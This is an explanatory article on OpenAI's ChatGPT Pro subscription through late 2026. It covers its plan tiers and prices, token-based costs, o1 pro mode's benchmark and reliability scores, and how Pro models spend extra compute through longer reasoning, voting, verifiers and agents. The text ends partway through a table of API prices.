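# ChatGPT Pro: OpenAI's highest-priced personal subscription, December 2024 to December 2026

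## What ChatGPT Pro is and when it was announced

ChatGPT Pro is the most expensive subscription that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells to individuals. OpenAI announced it on December 5, 2024, as a single plan at $200 a month, under the line "Broadening usage of frontier AI", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported the launch that afternoon and described a higher-priced tier with unlimited access to the company's most powerful models.

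Two years after its announcement, the name ChatGPT Pro covers three plans. OpenAI's current help page, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, lists Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, each named for its monthly price in US dollars. The $200 plan was the only one for sixteen months. In April 2026, OpenAI added the $100 plan, priced between the $200 plan and the $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription, as Business Today's *OpenAI introduces new ChatGPT Pro Plan* (2026) reported. The newest plan, Pro 500, appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) under September 29, 2026, the day of the company's developer conference, DevDay. Constantin (2026) covered the launch that day in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*.

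As of December 6, 2026, OpenAI has announced no new Pro plan this month, but it plans to change the usage limits on existing plans. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*, OpenAI has been testing a single usage allowance that covers both ordinary chat and Work, ChatGPT's agent for long office tasks. Some Pro subscribers already have the shared allowance, and the rest, along with Plus and Business subscribers, should get it in December. Heavy users may reach their limits sooner as a result.

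In 2024, OpenAI explained ChatGPT Pro's $200 price by saying that more capable models take significantly more computing power to run. This is true because of how these models produce an answer.

### Why a longer answer costs more

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, which sets the billions of internal numbers it uses to make these predictions. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short units of text, often part of a word. Given a question, it produces one token, then the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next. A 500-token answer takes roughly 500 runs, each of which briefly occupies expensive chips.

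Training also takes a great deal of computing, but the developer does it before customers use the model, and the amount doesn't depend on how many questions they later ask. Answering each question takes further computing, usually called inference compute. A customer who asks twice as many questions, or gets answers twice as long, uses about twice as much of it.

Reasoning models cost even more to run. They are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. A two-line reply may require thousands of tokens of this text, most of which the user never reads. OpenAI was referring to this kind of expense when it described o1 pro mode, the main new feature of the 2024 subscription, as a version of its o1 model that "uses more compute to think harder". Answers took long enough that ChatGPT displayed a progress bar.

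Customers can now choose, within limits, how much of this work to buy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a developer page about a 2026 model, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and a maximum of 128,000 output tokens.

OpenAI's price lists make the effect easy to see. The rate card that OpenAI publishes for its Enterprise customers, which are large organisations, sets three prices per million tokens for each model: one for input (what the model reads), one for cached input (text the system has already processed and can partly reuse) and one for output (what the model writes). The charge for a request is:

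cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

GPT-6, the model used for ordinary chat on the Enterprise plan, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Pro costs $10 and $50. Output costs more for both models, which makes sense because a model can process a whole question in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time.

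Suppose someone sends GPT-6 a 1,000-token question and gets a 1,000-token answer with no reasoning. That costs 1.2 cents. If the model first writes 19,000 tokens of reasoning, the same visible answer costs 20.2 cents, about seventeen times as much. The longer version costs $1.01 on GPT-6 Pro. These token counts are invented, and a higher setting will usually change the count as well as the rate. According to the rate card, more reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can raise the total.

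A list price isn't the same as what the computing costs OpenAI, and the amount of computing behind a given result changes over time. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the November 2026 price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth below GPT-6 Astra's. By OpenAI's account, the new model also scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price cut alone can't explain that saving, so most of it presumably came from the model writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models get better results from "fewer output tokens", and that subscribers can therefore get more done within their limits.

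### A flat fee or a price per token

OpenAI charges for its models in two main ways. Programmers who build the models into their own software pay by the token to use the API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Most ChatGPT users either pay a flat monthly subscription or use it for free.

API customers bear the risk of heavy use themselves, since a customer who asks for ten times as much output pays about ten times as much. A subscriber on an unlimited plan pays the same each month however much they use it, so OpenAI covers the added cost of heavy use.

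At the November API price, $200 buys five million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra. If each answer takes 20,000 tokens, as in the example above, that is about 250 answers a month, or eight a day. Paying by the token is cheaper for someone who needs two answers a day, at least for plain questions and answers, but the flat $200 is much cheaper for someone who needs fifty. The comparison is rough because a subscription also includes image creation, file uploads and agents, which an API customer would have to pay for or build separately. Still, the heaviest users have the strongest reason to sign up for an expensive flat plan, and they also cost the most to serve.

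Current subscriptions include a usage allowance for the agent Work and the programming agent Codex, and subscribers who use it up can buy credits to continue. API use is still billed separately. In October 2026, OpenAI began offering eligible Pro subscribers promotional API credits, which are separate from the credits that extend ChatGPT use.

### The personal plans in late 2026

OpenAI's other personal plans are Free, Go and Plus, and it has separate plans for companies and universities. The Go and Plus prices below are the US prices OpenAI gave in January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Go's price differs in some other countries. The models listed are those that have answered questions in the Chat tab since October 2026.

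| Plan | US price per month | Model in ordinary chat | Main difference |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Lowest limits |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | More messages, uploads and images than Free |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Stronger model and higher limits than Go |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Sol | Weekly quota of GPT-6 Pro messages; more use of Work and Codex |
| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Sol | More usage than Pro 100 |
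| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Sol | Most usage; a faster service called Ultrafast |

Luna, Sol and Astra are models in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, listed here in increasing order of capability and price. On the Enterprise rate card, Sol's tokens cost twenty times as much as Luna's, and Astra's cost five times as much as Sol's, or a hundred times as much as Luna's. (Luna's rate is for Work and Codex, because the card lists no Luna price for chat.) These rates don't directly measure what a Free user costs OpenAI, but higher-priced plans closely track access to higher-priced models. People who pay nothing or $8 get Luna, and Astra becomes available at the top of the plan range.

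The table shows a crowded range at one point in time. In January 2026 there were only three paid personal plans: Go, Plus and a single Pro. OpenAI recommended Go for everyday writing, learning and image creation, Plus for work that needs deeper reasoning, and Pro for "AI power users". Those recommendations have changed little since. OpenAI also said then that it would soon test ads on Free and Go in the US but keep Plus and Pro ad-free.

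The audience for all this is very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Two things named Pro

OpenAI uses the word "Pro" for both a subscription and a type of model. ChatGPT Pro is a monthly subscription. GPT-6 Pro is, more exactly, a way of running the model GPT-6 Astra that uses more computing on each answer than ordinary chat does. Its predecessors include o1 pro mode from 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the top model in the subscription at the start of 2026. In ChatGPT today, Pro is an option on the same menu as the reasoning levels, which otherwise run from Instant to Extra High.

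The Pro model answers only when a subscriber selects it. At the ordinary settings, a Pro 200 subscriber gets GPT-6 Sol, as a Plus subscriber would. OpenAI limits how many messages subscribers on each Pro plan can send to the Pro model each week. That quota is separate from the allowance for Work and Codex, so a subscriber may run out of one and still have plenty of the other.

Using the Pro model also does not require the subscription. An Enterprise customer on a token-based contract can use GPT-6 Pro without a personal plan, at five times the token price of GPT-6. OpenAI's test scores for a "Pro" model therefore describe the model at that setting and do not indicate the quality of the answers that Pro subscribers get most of the time.

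### What OpenAI sold before Pro

Until December 2024, OpenAI's most expensive ChatGPT subscription for individuals was ChatGPT Plus, which it introduced in early 2023 at $20 a month and still sold at that price three years later. ChatGPT Pro launched in December 2024 at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, which Plus subscribers could use. The finished o1 came out on the same day as ChatGPT Pro, which included unlimited use of o1 as well as o1 pro mode, which used more computing power.

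OpenAI compared o1 and o1 pro mode with o1-preview, and reported in its announcement that o1 pro mode did better than both other models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in its article *Higher Reasoning* that o1 and o1 pro mode were both less likely than o1-preview to generate false or irrelevant information. This result came from two of OpenAI's own tests, SimpleQA, which has questions on subjects such as science, geography and history, and PersonQA, which has questions about people. Of the two improvements, from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o1 pro mode, only the second depended on the extra computing that gave Pro its name.

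## The plan OpenAI launched in December 2024

OpenAI presented ChatGPT Pro in a livestream, the first of twelve it planned for that December. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that heavy users of ChatGPT "want more compute than $20 a month can buy", according to GoTranscript's *OpenAI Launches O1 Model and ChatGPT Pro Tier (Full Transcript)*. Plus subscribers, who paid $180 a month less than Pro subscribers, also got the finished o1.

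### What $200 a month bought

Pro included unlimited access to o1, o1-mini (a smaller, faster reasoning model), GPT-4o (OpenAI's general-purpose model) and Advanced Voice (spoken conversation with ChatGPT). Plus subscribers had limits on the reasoning models, though accounts of those limits differ. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI releases $200 ChatGPT-Pro* put them at 50 messages a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini, while ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT Pro* gave 50 a day each for o1 and o1-mini. A limit of 50 a week allows ten messages per working day, which someone doing technical work could easily use up in a morning.

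The plan also included o1 pro mode, which no other plan had. Jason Wei, one of the researchers who built o1, demonstrated it in the livestream with a chemistry problem that o1-preview usually got wrong. The task was to name a protein that met six criteria. Dozens of proteins might meet any one criterion, so the model had to think of candidates and check each against the whole list. Wei expected this to take one to three minutes, but the model gave the correct answer in 53 seconds. One prepared example is weak evidence of quality, but it shows what kind of question OpenAI intended the mode for.

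Subscribers got this stronger model in a chat window with few features. At launch, o1 could read images but could not browse the web or accept other types of files, and it was not yet available through the API. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o1 Turns Pro*, a review from that month, called the lack of a connection to a browser or code editor a major weakness. Programmers had to paste code into the chat and paste the answer back.

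OpenAI aimed the plan at "researchers, engineers, and other individuals who use research-grade intelligence daily". It said it expected to add "more powerful, compute-intensive productivity features" and to bring many of them to its cheaper plans. The first addition, released within days, was Sora, which makes video clips from written descriptions. ITPro reported that Plus subscribers could make 50 priority videos a month at a resolution of up to 720p, while Pro subscribers could make 500 at up to 1080p, plus an unlimited number in a slower queue.

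### The conditions on "unlimited"

The unlimited access was subject to a fair-use policy, which made it "near unlimited", as ITPro put it. TechTarget's *OpenAI targets knowledge workers with pricy ChatGPT Pro* reported that use had to be reasonable and that OpenAI specifically prohibited extracting data automatically, sharing an account, and reselling access.

These rules all limit a subscription to what one person can do by hand. Someone typing questions and reading the replies can send perhaps a few hundred a day. A script, a group of friends sharing a password, or a business running its own product on a $200 account can send thousands, and OpenAI would have to pay for the computing.

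A later version of OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Pro?* repeated the prohibitions and warned that safeguards against misuse "may occasionally involve a temporary restriction on your usage". The current page still makes any unlimited access "subject to abuse guardrails".

On launch day, it was unclear whether the $200 plan included unlimited use of o1 pro mode, its main new feature. OpenAI's announcement used the word "unlimited" for o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o and Advanced Voice, then introduced pro mode in a separate sentence. Mowshowitz took the unlimited offer to include pro mode. ITPro thought OpenAI's pricing page suggested a limit, and *Higher Reasoning* noted that the company had not clarified the point.

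### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI offered two kinds of evidence that pro mode was better than o1. The first came from outside experts, who found its answers more reliably accurate and more comprehensive, especially in data science, programming and the analysis of case law. OpenAI gave no figures for this, but it did for the next Pro model, o3-pro, in June 2025. Testers preferred o3-pro to the ordinary o3 on 64% of queries, according to *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* (Johnivan, 2025).

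The other evidence came from three standard tests, which OpenAI had already used for o1-preview in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024):

- AIME 2024 is that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad.
- Codeforces is a site for programming contests. OpenAI gave the results as a percentile, meaning the share of human competitors the model would outrank.
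- GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in physics, biology and chemistry. GPQA stands for "Google-proof question answering", because a web search is not much help with them.

OpenAI scored the models in two ways. The ordinary score counts one attempt at each question. The stricter one, which OpenAI called "4/4 reliability", counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four of four attempts. Weights & Biases reported these results:

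| Test and scoring | o1 | o1 pro mode | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 78% | 86% | 8 |
| AIME 2024, 4/4 | 67% | 80% | 13 |
| Codeforces percentile, one attempt | 89 | 90 | 1 |
| Codeforces percentile, 4/4 | 64 | 75 | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 76% | 79% | 3 |

Pro mode scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, or 74% under the 4/4 rule, according to OpenAI figures that Johnivan reproduced. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches o1 and ChatGPT Pro for $200 per month* reported that pro mode still beat o1 on this benchmark.

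With one attempt per question, the improvement is modest in mathematics, small in science and close to nothing in programming, at one percentile point. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s new Pro subscription will cost you $200 per month* also quoted OpenAI's figure of 75% fewer errors on easier contest questions, which the company considered closer to everyday programming. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate OpenAI started from, because a fall from 4% to 1% and a fall from 40% to 10% are both 75% reductions.

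The 4/4 gains are larger. OpenAI presented reliability as pro mode's main strength, and Altman said users had been asking for it.

For the Codeforces version of the test, OpenAI had the model write four solutions each time and submitted the worst of them. A simple count of questions solved four times out of four doesn't fit Codeforces, because contestants there can submit several solutions to a problem. With the worst solution submitted, pro mode dropped from the 90th to the 75th percentile, and o1 dropped much further.

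### What four out of four measures

Suppose a model has the same chance, *p*, of getting each question right, and suppose its attempts are independent, as coin tosses are. Its chance of being right four times in a row is then *p* × *p* × *p* × *p*, or *p*⁴. With the single-attempt scores on AIME, that gives:

o1: 0.78⁴ ≈ 0.37

o1 pro mode: 0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55

OpenAI's actual 4/4 scores were 67% and 80%, far above 37% and 55%. This is probably because the model gets most questions right nearly every time and makes most of its errors on a few. A model that averages 86% would score 55% at 4/4 if every question were equally hard for it, and 86% if it got each question either always right or always wrong. Pro mode's 80% is close to the top of that range.

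An invented example shows the sort of pattern that would produce these scores. AIME 2024 has 30 questions. Sort them into those the model always gets right, those it gets right half the time, and those it never gets right:

| Invented pattern | Always right | Right half the time | Never right | One attempt | 4/4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like o1 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 78% | 68% |
| Like o1 pro mode | 24 | 4 | 2 | 87% | 81% |

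Other patterns would fit about as well, but in this one pro mode mostly makes the model dependable on questions that o1 already got right some of the time. It barely reduces the number of questions that the model can't do at all.

At least one early user had the same impression. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found few problems that pro mode could solve and o1 couldn't solve at all. More often, pro mode seemed to raise the success rate from about 50% to about 90%. Under the 4/4 rule, that would raise the chance of passing from about 6% to about 66%, because the model has to be right four times in a row.

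Tests of o1-preview provide direct evidence of such clustering. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes giving the model the same mathematics exam more than once. The model scored a perfect 76 points the first time and 74 the second, losing both points on the question that students had found hardest. In twenty further attempts at that question, it was wrong eight times. On two other questions, it was wrong five and six times out of twenty.

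The 80% figure is for pro mode answering the same AIME question correctly four times, not four different questions. The chance of getting four randomly picked questions all right, as estimated above, is about 55% for pro mode and 37% for o1. The gap between these estimates supports OpenAI's case. Altman said in the livestream that the improvements "may look small" but matter in complex work, and a job with four steps, each as hard as an AIME question and with nobody checking in between, would succeed about 1.5 times as often with pro mode as with o1.

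### How far to trust the scores

On an exam of only 30 questions, 4/4 scores of 67% and 80% correspond to 20 and 24 questions, so the 13-point gain is a difference of four questions. Even if pro mode solved everything o1 did and four more, chance could be part of the explanation, since four coin tosses all come up heads one time in sixteen. Pro mode also did better on Codeforces and GPQA Diamond, which makes a pure fluke less likely.

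The stricter scoring also makes the improvement look bigger than it is. On AIME, the failure rate fell from 22% to 14% on single attempts, a reduction of 36%, and from 33% to 20% at 4/4, a reduction of 39%. These proportional reductions are nearly the same, and the gain in points is larger at 4/4 mostly because o1 had a higher failure rate to begin with under that scoring.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose which ones to publish. It probably didn't inflate the scores. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA results with its standardised runs, for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most matched closely. The choice of tests is a bigger worry. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, an online collection of results for o1 and similar models, warns that researchers tend to test where they expect improvement and may be less likely to report failures. OpenAI's three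 tests covered mathematics, programming and science, where it expected a reasoning model to do well, so the results are little evidence of whether pro mode would write a better report.

Reliability was a sensible thing to measure, and researchers now often score AI agents in a similar way. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, gave each model five attempts at each task. The models all scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed. The strongest models' all-five scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average scores. On AIME in 2024, o1 had lost 11 points under the 4/4 rule and pro mode had lost 6, though the tests are too different for a close comparison.

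Later models have passed o1 pro mode's scores. A year after ChatGPT Pro launched, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 100% on the 2025 AIME and 92.4% on GPQA Diamond.

### First reactions to the price

Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that $2,400 a year would be "still a win" if it made a worker on $200,000 more productive. Such a worker costs about $100 an hour, so the subscription pays for itself if it saves two hours a month. But Pro is only worth buying if the worker couldn't save the same two hours with o1 on the $20 plan.

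The comparison with a $200,000 salary was irrelevant to most people. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that the price put the plan out of reach for many casual users, "leaving only the serious users". Digital Trends called the price "exorbitant" and doubted that people would pay so much for a product that still often gave wrong answers confidently.

Other critics thought most users would hardly notice the difference even if they could afford the plan. Romero (2024) wrote on launch day, in *OpenAI Announces o1 Model And ChatGPT Pro ($200/Mo)*, that pro mode was only slightly better than o1, and mainly on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Romero saw little appeal beyond unlimited access for people who hit their message limit every day, and asked who would pay $200 for a promise of future features.

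Altman largely agreed about who should buy it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the free plan or Plus would be best for almost everyone, and that Pro was for the small percentage who kept hitting limits and wanted more intelligence for "truly difficult problems". In an early poll of Mowshowitz's readers, a majority said the plan mostly wasn't worth the price. The general public would presumably have been even less keen, since these readers were people who read long reviews of AI models, and 17% said they had already tried it.

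Mowshowitz disagreed with Altman, at least about professional programmers, who he thought would get their money's worth from "a few tricky spots each month". Several programmers quoted in the review gave accounts that supported this. One said that pro mode had completed a painful rewrite of a file that no other model had come close to completing, and another claimed to have got $200 worth of coding done in a weekend. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported new ideas for a cancer therapy project, though OpenAI had picked Unutmaz for one of its free research subscriptions.

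Some specialists were not convinced. One tester preferred a competing model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for programming because its code was easier to maintain, and recommended pro mode only for specialised work at PhD level. Another found pro mode very useful for recalling facts but disappointing at mathematics, the subject in which OpenAI had reported its largest single-attempt gain. Mowshowitz advised using Sonnet for small changes and cleaner code, and using pro mode when Sonnet kept failing.

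## How Pro models spend more computing on a question

When OpenAI launched o1 pro mode, it said that the mode used more computing on each question, but not how. Extra computing can improve answers in several ways. A model can reason for longer, make several attempts and either take a vote or let a checker choose, or split the work among several agents. Developers can combine these methods, and each stops improving answers at a different point. OpenAI has confirmed that particular Pro models use some of them, but outsiders have to guess about the rest.

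### Reasoning for longer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it writes, so if it has to answer straight away, it does little more computing for a hard question than for an easy one. It can do more by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then read both results back when it adds them. Over a longer stretch of reasoning, it can also catch a mistake and try another approach.

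*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) made this technique widely known. Its lead author, Jason Wei, later demonstrated o1 pro mode in OpenAI's livestream. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question, and large models copied the step-by-step style and solved more of the problems. OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1 to work this way without examples.

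Programmers who use the API can set how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI says the reasoning for one response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and that models use fewer on simple tasks even at the same setting. It advises programmers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. If the token limit is too low, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the customer pays for the tokens used without getting an answer.

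Willison (2026) reported in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* what it cost to have the new models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting, 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". At $40 per million output tokens, those costs correspond to about 2,900, 4,400 and 22,000 tokens. The most expensive drawing had the most detail, but the cheapest was already a recognisable pelican on a bicycle.

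Extra reasoning has diminishing returns in more serious work too. OpenAI recommends "xhigh" only to programmers whose own tests show a clear benefit. An earlier version of its guide, *Reasoning models*, advised them to treat effort as "a tuning knob, not the primary way to recover quality". Once a model has worked through a problem and checked the result, further reasoning may add little. It also can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up.

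Longer reasoning sometimes makes the answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and some models became more distracted by those details as they reasoned longer.

Longer reasoning is also slow. The model writes one token after another, so ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as long.

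### Several attempts and a vote

Separate attempts can run at the same time on different chips, so ten take only as long as the slowest one. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random from those the model rates as likely.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues had a model work through each problem many times and kept the most common final answer. This helps because different correct approaches often reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones.

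Suppose each attempt at a question is right 70% of the time and the attempts are independent. This is a realistic figure: in the repeated exam described earlier, o1-preview got one of the questions right in 14 of 20 attempts. A majority of three is right if all three attempts are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 0.78

The second term is multiplied by 3 because any one of the three attempts could be the wrong one. The same calculation for five attempts gives 84%.

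Now suppose each attempt is right only 40% of the time, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 ≈ 0.35

The vote has made a right answer less likely, and more attempts will make it even less likely. But if the wrong answers are all different, the right answer can win with well under half the votes. The table shows how often the vote is right in each case, with ties broken at random.

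| Each attempt right | Wrong answers | 1 attempt | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | All the same | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 40% | All the same | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 21% |
| 40% | All different | 40% | 50% | 71% | 94% | over 99% |

Voting selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so voting lowers accuracy whenever the model is wrong more often than right. Voting works much better on AIME, the mathematics exam that OpenAI used to test o1 pro mode, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same one. A wrong answer can still win the vote if the model keeps making the same mistake.

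Even in the favourable 70% case, the gains shrink as attempts are added. The first two extra attempts add eight points, and the next two add five. Later, it takes six more attempts, from nine to fifteen, to add another five points.

On real exams, accuracy rises even more slowly with extra attempts, because voting doesn't help on questions that the model always gets right or on those where its most common answer is wrong. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 post about o1, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with a single attempt and 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers.

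Riley Goodside had the impression that o1 pro mode raised the success rate on some problems from about 50% to about 90%. Voting might explain this. A vote among six attempts would produce that improvement if every wrong answer were different, but if the model always gave the same wrong answer, no number of attempts would raise the rate above 50%. Longer reasoning could also have produced the improvement, so Goodside's impression doesn't show which method OpenAI used.

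A more basic limit is that the software must be able to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy with numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two good legal memos or two working programs will almost never match word for word.

### Several attempts and a checker

A checker can find a right answer that came up only once among many attempts. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried this on school mathematics problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The first model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system kept the one the verifier scored highest.

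If a checker can always recognize a correct answer, only one attempt needs to be right. When each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With five attempts, it is 92%. Choosing the answer by vote instead could lower the chance of getting it right to 35% with three attempts and 32% with five.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, models succeeded at least once in five attempts far more often than they succeeded in all five, which suggests how much a perfect checker could add. If a person or program had picked out the successful attempt each time, even the least reliable model in that test would have looked good.

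Few checkers are perfect, and their errors matter more on harder questions. A checker might accept every right answer and, by mistake, one in ten wrong ones. If the model is right 40% of the time, a hundred attempts produce 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 40 right answers and about six wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 87% of the time. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the checker accepts two right answers and about ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to a thousand would not change that percentage.

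Cobbe and colleagues' results improved with more attempts up to a few hundred, then got worse because the additional attempts included wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising over thousands of attempts. But the results from selecting answers by voting or with scoring models levelled off after several hundred, because these methods failed to pick out the correct answers.

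In the same September 2024 post, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 93% on AIME when it generated 1,000 answers to each problem and a learned scoring method chose among them. That was ten percentage points higher than with the 64-answer vote. Because o1 also made more attempts, the comparison doesn't show how much the scoring method contributed.

Very large numbers of attempts make most sense in fields with much better ways to check answers, such as programming and mathematics. A programmer can run code against tests, and software such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof line by line. The checker for a business strategy or an essay is usually another language model, which may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

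### Agents that divide the task

Agents can split a question into parts, whereas with a vote or a checker every attempt tackles the whole question. To compare tax rules in ten countries, for example, a separate agent could research each country while a lead agent assigns the work and combines the results.

Anthropic, a rival developer, described a system of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The system worked well for broad research with many separate things to look up. Anthropic thought it was a poor fit for jobs whose parts depend heavily on one another, and said that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. The system used many times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

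Dependence between the parts of a task limits the gain in speed. For example, if a quarter of a task has to happen in order and ten agents share the rest equally, the task takes 32.5% of its original time, so it finishes about three times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than four times as fast.

Splitting a task among agents doesn't by itself make the answer more reliable, because each part gets only one attempt, unlike a question that the system tries five times. If ten agents each get their part right 95% of the time and the final answer needs all ten parts, the answer is right only about 60% of the time. To improve on that, the lead agent has to check the parts or have more than one agent work on the important ones, and both use more tokens. The main benefits of splitting a task are that it is faster and lets the system take on a job too large for one agent to keep track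 of.

OpenAI now trains its models to work this way. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra can divide work and delegate it to "subagents" that run in parallel. By default, it may delegate less often than a programmer would like, so OpenAI supplies a ready-made instruction to delegate whenever that could save time or improve quality.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about each Pro model

OpenAI hides a Pro model's reasoning from API customers, so outsiders can't read it to find out how the model works. Customers can see how many reasoning tokens they paid for and, on some models, a summary of the reasoning. Most of what the public knows about how Pro models work comes from OpenAI's short descriptions.

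When OpenAI launched o1 pro mode in December 2024, it wrote that the mode "thinks longer for the most reliable responses". Before releasing it through the API, the company told developers that o1-pro used techniques beyond longer thinking, unlike a high effort setting, which makes a model think longer in a single turn. OpenAI didn't name the techniques. The obvious guess is that o1-pro makes several attempts at a question and uses a vote or a checker to choose the answer. That would fit the large gains in 4/4 reliability, but those scores don't rule out other explanations.

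OpenAI described o3-pro in much the same terms when it released the model in June 2025. Third-party guides for programmers describe o3-pro as the ordinary o3 with longer reasoning and more checking of its own work. This is plausible, but it goes beyond OpenAI's description.

OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5 Pro, which replaced o3-pro in August 2025. It said that the model used parallel test-time compute (another name for inference compute), meaning that it ran more than one line of reasoning at once. This confirmed that a Pro model did more than write a longer chain of reasoning, but OpenAI did not say how many lines the model ran or whether it used a vote, a checker or a final round of reasoning to turn them into one answer.

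For the next several releases, Pro remained a separate model in the API. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and in mid-2026 it was recommending GPT-5.5 Pro for harder problems when customers could accept a longer wait.

With GPT-5.6, Pro became a setting. In the API, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have two modes, "standard" and "pro", which programmers choose separately from the reasoning effort. For example, they can run pro mode at medium effort or standard mode at a higher effort. Companies with ChatGPT Enterprise have had a similar choice between Pro Standard and Pro Extended.

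This separation suggests that pro mode does more than make the model reason for longer, since the effort setting already does much the same. OpenAI also says that pro mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer", which suggests several pieces of work, but it doesn't say what they are. GPT-5.6 also launched with ultra mode, which coordinates several agents in parallel, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT Work Powered by Latest Model GPT 5.6*.

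A subscriber who moves from Extra High to GPT-6 Pro switches from GPT-6 Sol to the stronger GPT-6 Astra and also gets more computing per answer, so they can't tell which change improved the result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers can still select GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol shows the effect of extra computing more clearly.

On October 16, 2026, OpenAI added multiple agents to GPT-6 Pro in the chat tab. The agents can work on different parts of a task in parallel, and users can follow their progress and open finished tasks to see what each agent did. OpenAI announced faster responses in the same update. Users can now see more of the method than with any earlier Pro model, but only how the work is divided. What happens inside each agent is as hidden as before, and OpenAI doesn't say how often GPT-6 Pro splits up a question.

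The current Pro option in ChatGPT uses an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest, which came out in November 2026. OpenAI offers Astra to subscribers only in Work and Codex, so ChatGPT has no GPT-6.2 Pro option. The API probably has one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 models support pro mode, without naming GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page on the launch in the software directory TrustList, also reports that a Pro version is on sale through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models.

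### What API prices suggest

API prices are another clue to how much extra computing a Pro model uses. The table lists them in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second. TestingCatalog (2025) reported the GPT-5.2 prices.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Pro price compared with standard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
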